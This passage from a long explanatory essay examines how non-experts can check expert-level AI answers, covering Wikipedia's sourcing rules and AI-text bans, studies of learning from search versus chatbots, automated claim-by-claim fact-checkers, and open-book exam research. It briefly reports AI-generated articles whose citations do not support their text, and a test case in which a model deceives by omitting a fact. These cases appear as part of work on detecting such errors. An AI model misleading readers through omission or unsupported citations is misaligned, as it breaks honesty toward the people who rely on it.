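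By Goldman's reasoning, the five textbooks add no evidence to the review they copied. But the editor sees five reputable books, and can discover their common origin only by tracing the number back through their references, if they give any. The chemist could publish her measurement, and editors could then cite it. They might still give the old figure more prominence because it appears in five books and hers in only one article.

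The policy does allow editors to leave out verifiable material if they agree that it doesn't improve the article. *Verifiable but not false*, a Wikipedia essay, considers almost exactly this situation and concludes that five reliable sources making an incorrect claim don't justify repeating it. But editors can only follow that advice if they know the claim is incorrect, which in this case means believing the chemist.

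The rule is still sensible for a site that can't check who its editors are. If one in ten people who contradict the textbooks is right, accepting their word would add nine errors for every one it corrected.

### Rating the sources

Wikipedia editors argued about the same publications so often that in 2018 they began recording the results in the perennial sources list. It sorts sources into five groups: generally reliable, marginally reliable, generally unreliable, deprecated (which editors should almost never cite) and blacklisted. The first deprecated source was the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid that editors had largely banned in February 2017 for fabrication and poor fact-checking. *The Times* suggested in an editorial that the editors disliked the paper's opinions more than its inaccuracy.

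A rating can depend on the subject and the date. Wikipedia's editors rate the *New York Post* as marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. The technology site CNET has separate ratings for the years before its sale in 2020, the two years after the sale, and the period since November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written with AI.

The list saves a non-expert a lot of lateral reading, but other volunteers rated the sources by discussion, and most of them are presumably non-experts in most of what these publications cover. The discussions are public, so she can read the evidence behind a rating, but their outcome depends on who takes part. Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, while English Wikipedia has deprecated Iranian state outlets. A good rating also doesn't show that a particular article supports a particular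 sentence.

### How accurate are the articles?

In the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy, the journal *Nature* asked reviewers in December 2005 to look for mistakes in 42 Wikipedia science articles and the corresponding *Encyclopædia Britannica* articles. They found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, too few to show that such errors were equally common in both.

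Britannica called the study "fatally flawed". It objected that *Nature* had sometimes used excerpts, had not checked the reviewers' assertions, and had counted differences of editorial opinion as errors. *Nature* answered that any mistakes by the reviewers would not have favoured either side. Even if that is true, such mistakes could have made the two encyclopedias look more alike. If 50 of the errors counted against each were spurious, the real totals would be 112 for Wikipedia and 73 for Britannica, so Wikipedia would have about 50% more errors instead of about 30% more.

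Other comparisons from those years were fairly favorable to Wikipedia. In 2006 the historian Roy Rosenzweig compared 25 Wikipedia biographies of Americans with those in two other reference works, and found Wikipedia surprisingly accurate on names, dates and events. He described some of its errors as widely held but inaccurate beliefs, the kind of error one would expect a verifiability policy to let through. In 2007 the German magazine *c't* examined 56 topics in four digital encyclopedias and found no more errors in Wikipedia than in its commercial rivals.

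These results are about twenty years old, and Wikipedia changes daily. The comparisons were also limited to topics that other encyclopedias covered, which tend to be well known and have many editors on Wikipedia. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities, considers Wikipedia extremely accurate on the whole but says its short articles can be "total garbage". Someone checking an expert-level question may well need one of those.

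### Do the cited sources support the text?

An article can be accurate and still cite the wrong sources, and a reader who sees a footnote will often assume that an editor has checked it. Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, ran 3,078 new articles through an AI detector. The detector flagged 178 of them, or about 6%. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification. They contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant-looking sources, but the sources didn't contain the information.

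The share of unsupported sentences could be much lower than two-thirds. If one bad citation was enough for an article to fail, and each article had 20 cited sentences, an error rate of about one sentence in 18 would make two-thirds of the articles fail. Judging how much of the problem comes from AI would also require the failure rate for articles written by people.

Non-experts can often do this kind of check, because they only have to find out whether the source contains the statement, not whether the statement is true. But it is slow, and about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing the 178 articles. In the first half of 2026, the organisation kept using a detector and emailed participants when it flagged their text. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) stresses that the organisation doesn't treat a flag as proof.

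People still have to judge sources themselves when software suggests better ones. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* reports that when Wikipedia users tried SIDE, an AI system that proposes replacement references, they were twice as likely to prefer neither of the references offered as to prefer SIDE's suggestion.

### Rules on AI-generated text

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors gave administrators the power to quickly delete certain AI-generated articles (404 Media, *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*). A later guideline prohibited using large language models to write new articles from scratch. On March 20, 2026, editors accepted a broader ban (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*) by a vote of 40 to 2 (Information Age, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*). It covers existing articles as well as new ones (Adair, 2026,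 *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

The rule has two exceptions for article text, which Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces. Editors may let a model suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, provided they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they follow the site's guidance on such translations. According to the rule, even a copyedit can change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it. Wikipedia also mostly bans AI-generated images and comments, according to Diff's *AI and the Future of Wikimedia* (2026).

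Other language editions make their own rules:

- French Wikipedia banned AI-written articles in September 2026, with 92% of 113 voters in favour. Experienced editors may still use AI to summarise a source they have already read, according to KultureGeek's *Wikipédia en français interdit désormais l'IA générative pour rédiger des articles*.
- German Wikipedia had already adopted a comprehensive ban by the time of the English one, with a majority of almost two-thirds, as heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports.
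- Ukrainian Wikipedia prohibits AI-written articles but allows editors to use AI to look for authoritative sources, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Wikipedia has banned the creation and editing of articles using AI*.
- Russian Wikipedia stops short of a ban and asks for caution, manual checks and disclosure, according to Diff.

Unsupported text already broke the verifiability policy, so English Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated text mainly saves editors from checking each sentence of a text that took its author a minute to generate. The ban also excludes AI text that would have passed the check, but this loss is probably small if most AI-generated articles contain at least one bad citation.

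It's too early to tell how well the ban works. Volunteer editor Ellia Lebleu, who helped found a project to clean up AI text on Wikipedia, worked with the company behind one AI detector to estimate how much of that text there is. The detector flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*. Lebleu thinks the drop may reflect the new rules, or models whose text is harder to detect. The March ban can't have caused any part of the drop that came before it, although the earlier guideline might have.

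On September 24, 2026, English Wikipedia also turned on a warning for editors who paste in text containing traces left by a chatbot. Editors could presumably avoid the warning by retyping or cleaning the text. Lebleu reports that invented references have become much rarer because models can now look up real ones, but that citations that don't support the text are "extremely commonplace". Another volunteer has built an AI tool that compares statements with their sources. Lebleu considers it a first step towards filtering out clear cases, but notes that it may also be wrong.

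## What people learn while they search, and what they think they have learned

Once a searcher has found a reliable page, she still has to learn enough from it to judge the answer in front of her. Researchers who study "search as learning" measure how much people learn this way, usually by testing them on a topic before and after they search the web.

### Two ways to count a gain

The simplest measure of knowledge gain is the score after the search minus the score before it:

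gain = after − before.

If both tests use the same questions, this equals the net change. But someone who starts with a high score has little room to improve, so it also helps to express the gain as a share of what was left to learn:

(after − before) / (1 − before).

Suppose the chemistry rater judges 4 of 10 true/false statements about alkenes correctly, reads for five minutes, and gets 7 right. Her gain is 0.3, and her share is 0.3 / 0.6, or half of what she had left to learn. A student who goes from 8 to 9 gains only 0.1, but that is also half of what he had left to learn. The share exaggerates losses near the top of the scale. Dropping from 9 to 8 gives a share of −1, while dropping from 4 to 3 gives about −0.17.

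### Five minutes with a search engine

In *Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions* (2018), Yu, Gadiraju and colleagues studied 468 crowd workers across 11 topics, such as tornadoes and the Chinese author Sun Tzu. Each worker marked 10 to 45 statements about one topic as true, false or "I don't know", searched for as long as they liked, and then took a final test. The average session lasted just under five minutes and involved about two queries and five pages.

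Scores rose from about 41% to 59%, a gain of 18 percentage points, or 31% of what was left to learn. Nearly 70% of the workers improved. The topics varied a lot, as these four show (the last column is worked out from the averages):

| Topic | Before | After | Gain (points) | Share of what was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orcas Island | 34.7% | 65.5% | 30.8 | 47% |
| Altitude sickness | 55.9% | 70.7% | 14.8 | 33% |
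| Evolution | 34.1% | 48.2% | 14.1 | 21% |
| HIV | 66.3% | 71.7% | 5.4 | 16% |

People learned a third of what they didn't know about altitude sickness but only a fifth of what they didn't know about evolution, even though the two gains were almost the same in points.

The workers probably learned less than these gains suggest, because they had more reason to guess on the final test. Before the search, the researchers encouraged them not to guess and said their answers wouldn't affect their pay. On the final test, accuracy could earn them a bonus. "I don't know" counted as wrong both times, while a guess at a true/false statement is right half the time. A worker who learned nothing, but switched from "I don't know" to a guess on 37 of every 100 statements, would gain about 18 points. Some of the improvement was surely real, but no group took both tests without searching, so we can't tell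 how much.

The first test also shows people what to look for. A worker who has just got a statement about where carpenter bees nest wrong can look that up, but a rater checking an answer isn't told which facts matter.

### What predicts a gain

Workers who knew less at the start gained more, with a correlation of −0.65 between the first score and the gain. *Detecting, Understanding and Supporting Everyday Learning in Web Search* (2018) reports the same tendency among 500 people with 10 information needs.

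This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who score low on the first test partly through bad luck will tend to do better on the second without learning anything. If the two scores were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the gain would still correlate at about −0.71 with the first score.

A comparison between topics is more convincing. *Consulting Dr. Google* describes two online experiments in which people who searched for information about mental disorders learned something about social phobia, but not about depression or anorexia, which are better known. Searching therefore seems to teach people more about unfamiliar topics, at least when the material is easy to read. The biology novices who found papers "far too complex" also had plenty to learn, but their scores hardly changed.

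Time spent reading predicted gain better than anything else workers did during a session. The longest time a worker spent on a single page had a correlation of 0.31 with gain, which accounts for a little under a tenth of the variation in gain between workers. Gain had little or no correlation with the number of queries (0.05), the number of pages (−0.02) or the difficulty of the words in the query (at most 0.10). Word difficulty may have mattered little because a simple query such as "tornado" is enough to find a page about tornadoes. Longer reading may cause learning, but people who are interested in a topic or good at taking it in may also choose to read for longer.

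### Remembering a fact and using it

Almost all of this evidence is about remembering facts. A worker can learn that a statement about Orcas Island is true without being able to use it for anything else. Judging an expert-level answer usually takes understanding that transfers to a new case. After five minutes with a revision site, the chemistry rater could raise her score by correctly marking "the hydrogen attaches to the carbon that already has more hydrogens" as true, but she would still approve the wrong product.

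Yu and colleagues' tests are a poor guide to harder questions because of how they were built. The researchers tried out the statements on 100 people per topic and discarded any that proved too hard or ambiguous, such as those that more people got wrong than right. GPQA did nearly the opposite for its Diamond questions, keeping those that most non-experts got wrong.

*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) tested both kinds of learning. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning. One group used ChatGPT, and the other used Google with its AI summaries switched off. In the final test, participants answered recall questions, but they also had to interpret a nutrition label, judge two meal plans and write a plan of their own.

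The Google group averaged 12.9 points and the ChatGPT group 11.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.069 appears to come from a one-sided test, and the two-sided value would be about 0.14.

The groups differed more on two questions that required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned. On the nutrition label question, the share of the Google group who answered correctly rose from 62% before the eight days to 95% afterwards. In the ChatGPT group it fell from 64% to 57%, a difference of one person. On a question comparing animal and plant protein, 57% of the Google group and 21% of the ChatGPT group were correct at the end.

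Participants' diaries suggest a reason. One ChatGPT user wished for "an example of a real nutrition label". Another asked how much of each macronutrient (carbohydrate, protein and fat) a balanced meal should contain, and got a meal plan and then a grocery list. About 47% of the diary entries in the ChatGPT group mentioned taking away a finished product, such as a meal plan, compared with 6% in the Google group. A meal plan helps someone decide what to eat, but it doesn't teach her how to judge another plan. Similarly, a rater who asks a chatbot about a reaction may get a second answer to judge instead of a principle for judging the first.

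I'd expect this to hold more generally, but the study is too small to settle it.

Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Mittal and colleagues also compared the groups on each of nine multiple-choice questions, and neither difference would be statistically significant after the usual correction for nine comparisons.

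### Chatbot answers and web links

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, is a much larger project that points in the same direction, with seven experiments and 10,462 participants. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn less deeply from a summary because it spares them the work of finding and combining sources.

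*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the advice. In the second, 1,979 people did the same task, but everyone received the same results, either as a list of linked websites or as a summary. This makes it less likely that worse information from ChatGPT explains the outcome. The third compared Google's ordinary links with its AI Overviews, using advice on a healthier lifestyle as the task.

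People who read summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. Their advice was shorter and varied less from person to person. In another experiment, 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from rated advice based on AI answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

None of these outcomes measures knowledge directly, as a test would. Longer and more varied advice may reflect deeper knowledge, but it may also contain more mistakes. Variety is not clearly a good sign when a question has one right answer, since ten raters who all understood the methyl shift would give much the same explanation. The evaluators' ratings don't show whether the advice was correct unless the evaluators knew about gardening.

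*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) found no difference between people who researched a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with a search engine and those who used a chatbot. The study had 194 participants and was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and design before collecting data. After their research, search users listed on average 2.58 arguments they hadn't given before, and chatbot users listed 2.77. The two groups also reasoned about equally well (2.85 and 2.82 out of 4).

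The margin of error on the difference in new arguments runs from about 0.4 in favour of search to 0.8 in favour of the chatbot, so the result doesn't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Most participants didn't repeat the arguments they had listed at the start, so a "new" argument may be one they already knew. People also have less to learn about school uniforms than about an unfamiliar subject, which would make any difference between the tools harder to see.

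The chatbot users in this study spent longer on the task than the search users (479 seconds versus 329), whereas Melumad and Yun's AI users spent less time. If links are better for learning because they take more effort, this difference could explain why the two studies disagree, but their tasks and topics also differed.

Testing people again later is a harder test of learning. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) compared people who used ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or no aid on three tasks. On the first task, the ChatGPT group's scores dropped notably between the initial assessment and a later retention test, and the Google group's dropped less. The two groups still had similar retention scores on every task. ChatGPT users scored 65.5 on the first, 64.5 on the second and 39.9 on the third, while Google users scored 67.8, 63.1 and 40.6. The ChatGPT group therefore seems to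 have lost an early advantage on the first task.

Research on AI in education is more favourable. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025 that mostly found moderate to large positive effects on achievement and knowledge. But students often have a teacher to set problems and correct mistakes, and a rater working alone does not.

### Feeling that one knows

People may also overestimate what a search has taught them. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, reported nine experiments in which people who had searched online for explanations rated their own knowledge more highly, even on unrelated questions. For example, someone might look up how a zip works and then feel better able to explain how tornadoes form, despite having learned nothing about them. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding.

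The obvious alternative explanations don't fit the results well. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for time spent and content seen, according to the summary that Information Literacy (2015) quotes. It appeared even when the search found nothing. To check whether searchers had taken the question to mean "how well could you explain this with the internet's help?", the researchers asked people how active they expected their own brains to be while answering. Searchers expected more activity, which the study had linked to better explanations.

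Later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated it in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching. But Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence that searching changed people's judgments of their own knowledge. They also found that people who had searched for one thing were more likely to search for the next, which would not make a rater's work worse.

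Self-ratings of knowledge change easily. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* found that people rated their knowledge higher after an easy quiz and lower after a hard one. A quick, successful search might raise self-ratings in the same way as an easy quiz, though that wouldn't explain a rise after searches that found nothing. The comparison suggests that searching could raise self-ratings less, or even lower them, on expert-level questions, where it often feels more like a hard quiz.

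A higher self-rating doesn't by itself show overconfidence, because a person who used to underrate herself may now be more accurate. Researchers need to measure beginners' confidence and skill before and after a search to find out whether confidence grows faster than skill. The biology novices were clearly overconfident after searching, but that doesn't show whether searching caused their overconfidence.

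Searching doesn't always make people feel more capable. In the experiments on mental disorders, people felt no better prepared to make a health decision after searching, even when they had learned something. Melumad and Yun's participants who read AI summaries reported learning less, which matches the thinner advice they wrote. So people apparently notice some differences in how much they have learned.

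The chemistry rater would have a harder time noticing her mistake. She has learned a real rule and could explain it correctly, so she is right that she understood the page. Her mistake is thinking the rule is enough to settle this case. Asking her to predict the product for a few new compounds, including one in which a methyl group moves, would probably reveal this, but asking how well she understood the page wouldn't.

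## Facts that can be looked up, reasoning that cannot, and open-book examinations

The chemistry rater's mistake is easier to see if we split the chatbot's answer into separate claims. Suppose the full answer was: "Hydrogen bromide adds across the double bond. By Markovnikov's rule, the hydrogen goes to the carbon that already has more hydrogens. Here that is the carbon at the end of the chain, so the bromine goes to its neighbour, and the main product is 3-bromo-2,2-dimethylbutane." The table lists these claims, along with an assumption the chatbot never stated and a fact it left out.

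| Claim | In the answer? | How to check it | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bromide adds across carbon–carbon double bonds | Yes | Look it up | Yes |
| Markovnikov's rule puts the hydrogen on the carbon with more hydrogens | Yes | Look it up | Yes |
| In this compound, that is the end carbon | Yes | Look up a drawing of the molecule | Yes |
| The rule is enough to determine the main product here | Assumed | Judge whether the rule applies to this case | No |
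| The main product is 3-bromo-2,2-dimethylbutane | Yes | Infer it from the other claims | No |
| A methyl group moves partway through the reaction | Left out | Know that the answer needs it | Yes |

A claim is lookup-checkable if a rater can settle it by finding a single passage, without specialist inference. The claims about the addition, the rule and the end carbon are all lookup-checkable and true. The conclusion might also pass a lookup, because the reaction does produce some 3-bromo-2,2-dimethylbutane as a minor product. The rater could find a page that lists it among the products and overlook that it isn't the main one.

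The rater can't look up the false assumption until she notices that the answer depends on it.

### Claim-by-claim checking as an algorithm

AI researchers have automated this kind of check, mainly to measure how many factual mistakes models make in long answers. One well-known method is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which *HalluLens* (2025) describes. It has four steps:

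1. A language model splits the answer into individual facts.
2. For each fact, the model searches Google.
3. It labels the fact as supported or not supported by what it found.
4. The program combines the labels into a score.

If S facts have support and N do not, the score is

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where K is roughly the number of facts that readers want in an answer. With 40 supported facts, 10 unsupported ones and K = 100, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4 and the score is about 0.53.

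Counting facts this way works better for a biography, where a wrong birth year doesn't affect the list of books the person wrote, than for an argument, where one bad step can make the conclusion wrong. If SAFE catches the chatbot's wrong product and supports the other three claims in the answer, precision is 75%. Adding 16 true and relevant facts about the reaction would raise precision to 95%, but the answer would still name the wrong product.

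One procedure in *CLATTER* (2025) avoids this by rejecting the whole claim if any component lacks support. But this stricter rule also magnifies labelling mistakes. If a checker labels each fact correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, an entirely correct answer with 20 facts has only a 36% chance of passing.

The splitting step can also introduce mistakes. An example in *CLATTER*'s instructions splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five facts, one of which is "the doors are paint". The original sentence doesn't imply this, so under the strict rule a bad split could make a true claim fail. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several ways of splitting the same AI-written biographies. One method produced an average of 42.3 supported claims per biography, while two others produced about 32. The accuracy scores also changed with the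 method.

Results can also depend on where the program searches. To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a search of Wikipedia. The number of supported facts correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's, but the number of unsupported facts correlated at only 0.82. The researchers thought the change made very little difference overall, but the unsupported facts are the ones that matter to someone looking for errors.

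### What the splitting step loses

Most of these problems would shrink with better models, but the definition of a claim creates a harder one. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as a single indivisible fact that people can judge true or false without the surrounding text. This makes each claim easy to search for, but it removes linking words such as "so" and "therefore". For example, "The bromine goes to the second carbon" can stand alone as a claim, but the step from Markovnikov's rule to that conclusion can't.

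The instructions in *FactReasoner* (2025) also forbid adding anything that the text doesn't explicitly state. This is sensible because the model might otherwise invent claims, but it means that unstated assumptions and missing facts never reach the search step.

Some newer methods keep more of the context. *TriQua* (2026) lets the model read the question and surrounding text while it splits the answer, to help it work out what short phrases refer to. When the answer reports an opinion, the fact to check in *TriQua* is whether the opinion is held. That is reasonable for film reviews, but in an expert-level answer, "many chemists expect the Markovnikov product" would pass if many chemists do expect it, even if they are wrong in this case.

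*TRUST Agents* (2026) splits a statement into claims and keeps a logical formula that connects them. Its example, "The policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024", becomes claims about unemployment, wages and the period. All of them must hold, so the program gives no partial credit if only wages rose. The system can also list causal links between claims. This example needs one, because a checker may confirm from official figures that unemployment fell without establishing that the policy caused it. With the link listed, the checker at least knows that causation has to be judged too.

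Software can also check the step between claims when that step is arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, a program that looks up figures in companies' financial filings and passes the calculation to a logic solver. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. Few steps in medicine or chemistry are this easy to write as equations. *SoK* also found no general criterion for splitting a claim into parts without changing whether it is true.

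It also cites Chan and colleagues' point that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the evidence supports. Leaving something out is a common way to mislead. *DECOR* (2026), a method for detecting deception by AI models, checks for omissions by splitting up the background material instead of the answer. According to the background material in one test case, a college had no elite partnerships. The model left this out and wrote that they were "actively expanding", and *DECOR* marked the omission as serious.

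However, someone has to supply the background material. If the chemistry rater had a list of everything a good answer should mention, she would see at once that the methyl shift was missing, but the list would also have included the right product.

She does have one easy option, which is to ask which rules the answer relies on and search for exceptions to each. A search for "exceptions to Markovnikov's rule" uses only terms she already has, and it is likely to bring up rearrangements. She would still have to decide whether one occurs in this compound, but she would know what to look for. This only works when the exceptions have been written up under the rule's name. The method would be worth testing on real raters.

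### Answers that are hard to find but easy to confirm

In the chemistry example, the rater finds the relevant rule within a minute but still can't tell whether the answer is right. The 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, the test for search agents, have roughly the opposite difficulty. Their writers started from a fact and worked backwards to obscure clues.

Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of an engineer who won a certain prize, studied in a city that later hosted a certain event, and wrote a children's book. A searcher might have to look into hundreds of engineers. But if someone gives her a name, she can check it against the clues with only a few lookups and no training in engineering.

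*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test with 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. AI agents wrote the questions from live web pages, and every answer depends on something that became known in 2026, so that models can't answer from memory. On average, the evidence for a question comes from about four websites.

Six people with a master's degree or PhD and a background in language technology each tried to answer 100 questions. They could use a browser but no AI, and had up to two hours per question. They solved 24% of the English questions and 20% of the Chinese ones, or 22% overall, and gave up on the rest. Searchers solved more on LiveBrowseComp, 31%, though the questions for the two tests were selected differently.

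The 22% is inflated in one way, because people kept working after submitting a wrong answer, so they apparently learned that it was wrong. But people may also have tried less hard towards the end, which would have lowered the figure. Anyone who used the full two hours on every question they failed would have spent about 156 hours on those questions.

Checking the questions was much easier than answering them. Wang and colleagues considered testing the questions' quality by having people answer them, but decided that this was too hard. Instead, two team members received the evidence list for each of 400 questions. They found that the answer always followed from the evidence, that 94.2% of the lists were entirely correct, and that 90.8% of the questions were clear and matched their evidence.

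These checkers may have been lenient because they were judging their own team's test, and they had the large advantage of seeing the evidence. The comparison therefore shows how much easier the task becomes with sources supplied, but not how well an outsider would do with only a proposed answer. About 12% of the questions failed at least one check. If nobody could solve those, the six searchers solved about 25% of the rest.

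Some clues are also harder to confirm than others. The agents could make a question harder by adding an exclusion, such as "never worked for the government". One page can show that an engineer did work for the government, but a searcher who finds no such page may have missed it.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model that Wang and colleagues tested, answered 46.2% of the English questions when it could search the web, nearly twice the human rate. People without AI could still supervise a model like this reasonably well if it gave its sources and they opened them. Sources would help less on GPQA, because an outsider might not understand how they relate to the question.

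### Open-book examinations

Examinations are a more controlled way to see how much a reference helps, because examiners can give similar people the same kind of questions with and without a reference. The test-takers have nearly always studied the subject, so they should be better than non-experts at using what they find.

Older studies are surprisingly unfavourable to open books. *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies published up to June 2013. People tended to take longer on open-book exams and score higher on closed-book ones, particularly when they had prepared more for the closed-book exam, which suggests that a reference can't easily make up for less study. Another review, by Larwin and colleagues, found that open-book materials raised scores, especially when students had made the materials themselves. But making notes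 is also a way of studying, so that result doesn't show how much the notes helped during the exam.

Exam format may matter less for what people learn. *Does Test Format Affect Learning?* pooled 44 results from 3,499 people and found no significant difference between open-book and closed-book exams, although the margin of error was wide enough to include a large effect in favour of the closed-book format.

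The best experiment on professionals assigned the exam format at random to avoid differences between groups. In *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) had 825 US physicians take a trial version of the exam that internists sit to keep their certification. Some could use UpToDate, a reference that summarises medical evidence for doctors, and the others had no reference. Some physicians in each group had 15 minutes more than the usual time.

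Physicians with UpToDate averaged 110.3 seconds per question, compared with 79.2 seconds for those without it. They opened it for 45% of the questions, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017). If all the extra time went into those questions, each lookup took a little over a minute. Only 54% of the physicians who answered a survey afterwards said they had enough time to look things up.

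The exam became slightly better at telling stronger physicians from weaker ones when they could use UpToDate. The measure of how well each question separated high from low ability rose from 0.34 to 0.39. It would have fallen if UpToDate had let weaker physicians find whatever they didn't know. Kuehn (2017) reports that more skilled physicians seemed to gain more from the reference. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which runs the exam, expected little effect on how many people passed (ABIM, 2017).

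ABIM funded the study and employed three of its four authors, and UpToDate's owner stood to gain a customer. Both had an interest in finding that open-book exams work, but random assignment limits how much this could have affected the results. The exam didn't count towards certification, so physicians may have put less effort into looking things up than they would have on one that did.

Scores did rise with access to references on an exam that counted. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* compared 546 physicians who took a subspecialty exam with or without references between 2013 and 2016. After adjustment for their scores when they first qualified, physicians with references averaged 534 points, compared with 473 for those without. Physicians with references were also about 13 times more likely to finish a section with less than a minute left.

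### Recall questions and reasoning questions

A reference should help more with a forgotten fact than with a step of reasoning. Davies, McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, tested this after the pandemic forced Imperial College London to move its medical exams online. In 2019, 320 second-year students took a closed-book exam. In 2020, 337 students took an open-book exam on the same topics at home, with full internet access. Both exams had 128 multiple-choice questions and allowed about a minute per question.

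Two of the researchers sorted the questions by what they required. "Remember" questions asked for a fact, "understand" questions asked students to show that they grasped a concept, and "apply" questions asked them to use their knowledge on a new problem.

| Type of question | Closed book: questions | Average score | Open book: questions | Average score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
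| Remember | 82 | 73.0% | 79 | 88.7% | 15.7 |
| Understand | 42 | 70.1% | 43 | 84.8% | 14.7 |
| Apply | 4 | 73.8% | 6 | 81.3% | 7.5 |

Davies and colleagues combined the "understand" and "apply" questions, on which scores rose by 14.0 points. Scores on recall questions rose by only 1.7 points more, from which the researchers concluded that internet access helped more with recall. The difference was statistically significant in their analysis, but the two exams shared only 16 questions, and the analysis treated every student's answer as separate evidence even though hundreds of students answered the same few dozen questions. If we allow for how much scores varied from question to question, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so these exams can't show that recall gained more.

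Scores on "understand" questions were much higher with the internet, which is some evidence against the idea that reasoning can't be looked up. Davies and colleagues suggest that some explanations are available online, and that students may miss a reasoning question because they have forgotten a fact it depends on. For example, a student who has learned how the kidney regulates salt can finish the argument once she has looked up the name of a hormone. Scores rose least on the "apply" questions, which are closest to the chemistry rater's problem, but ten questions over two years are far too few to rely on.

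Nobody supervised the students in 2020. The medical school gave each student the questions in a different order to discourage conferring, but cheating could have raised the scores on both kinds of question.

Other exams give some support to the idea that open books help more with simple questions. *Effect of remote online exam delivery on student experience and performance* found that open-book delivery helped fourth-year medical students but not fifth-year students. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that the fourth-year questions were less complex and easier to check. Final-year students at Imperial also had the same median mark with and without open books. *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education* describes a study in which students with open books scored higher on multiple-choice and essay questions but lower on short-answer questions. Short-answer questions often ask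 for plain facts, so this result doesn't fully fit the pattern.

Davies and colleagues also advise examiners on how to make answers harder to look up. For example, they suggest giving a patient's haemoglobin level instead of saying that the patient is anaemic, so that students have to work out the search term. A student who knows what the number means can do this in a moment. A layperson can look up the normal range, but may not realise that this number matters most.

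### Time and cost of each extra right answer

A small trial by Doherty, Joorabchi and colleagues (2020), *Physiotherapists’ Use of Web-Based Information Resources to Fulfill Their Information Needs*, gives a better idea of how much searching helps. In random order, 38 practising physiotherapists took three 20-question tests, one without help, one with a web browser, and one with an app that searched PubMed, the Cochrane Library, Wikipedia and YouTube at once.

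They averaged 47% in 12 minutes without help and 63% in 27 minutes with the browser. That is about three more right answers for 15 more minutes, or nearly five minutes per extra right answer. They searched on about 11 of the 20 questions, so most searches didn't turn a wrong answer into a right one. They probably did some of them to confirm an answer they already had.

Participants took even longer with the app (34 minutes) and had a lower average score (58%), even though two of its four sources are well-regarded medical databases. They used the app on their phones and the browser on a laptop, so the differences may be due more to the device than to the sources. Still, the results suggest that limiting people to a few chosen collections isn't a sure way to improve their answers.

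Research on other professions and students has mostly found similar results. Maggio et al. (2019) reviewed studies of clinicians and found that electronic references were associated with more success in answering clinical questions, with mixed effects on speed. In *Comparison of Open-Book and Closed-Book Examinations* (Joseph, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), 30 nursing students who took an open-book test on reviving newborns averaged 13 marks, while 30 who took it closed-book averaged 10.

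### What this implies for people without training

These results don't carry over directly to non-experts. The closest evidence is an older experiment, *The Effect of Open- vs. Closed-Book Testing on Performance*, in which practising paediatricians and medical students took the same paediatrics exam. Books significantly raised the students' average but not the paediatricians'. This narrowed the gap, but the paediatricians still scored higher than the students with or without books.

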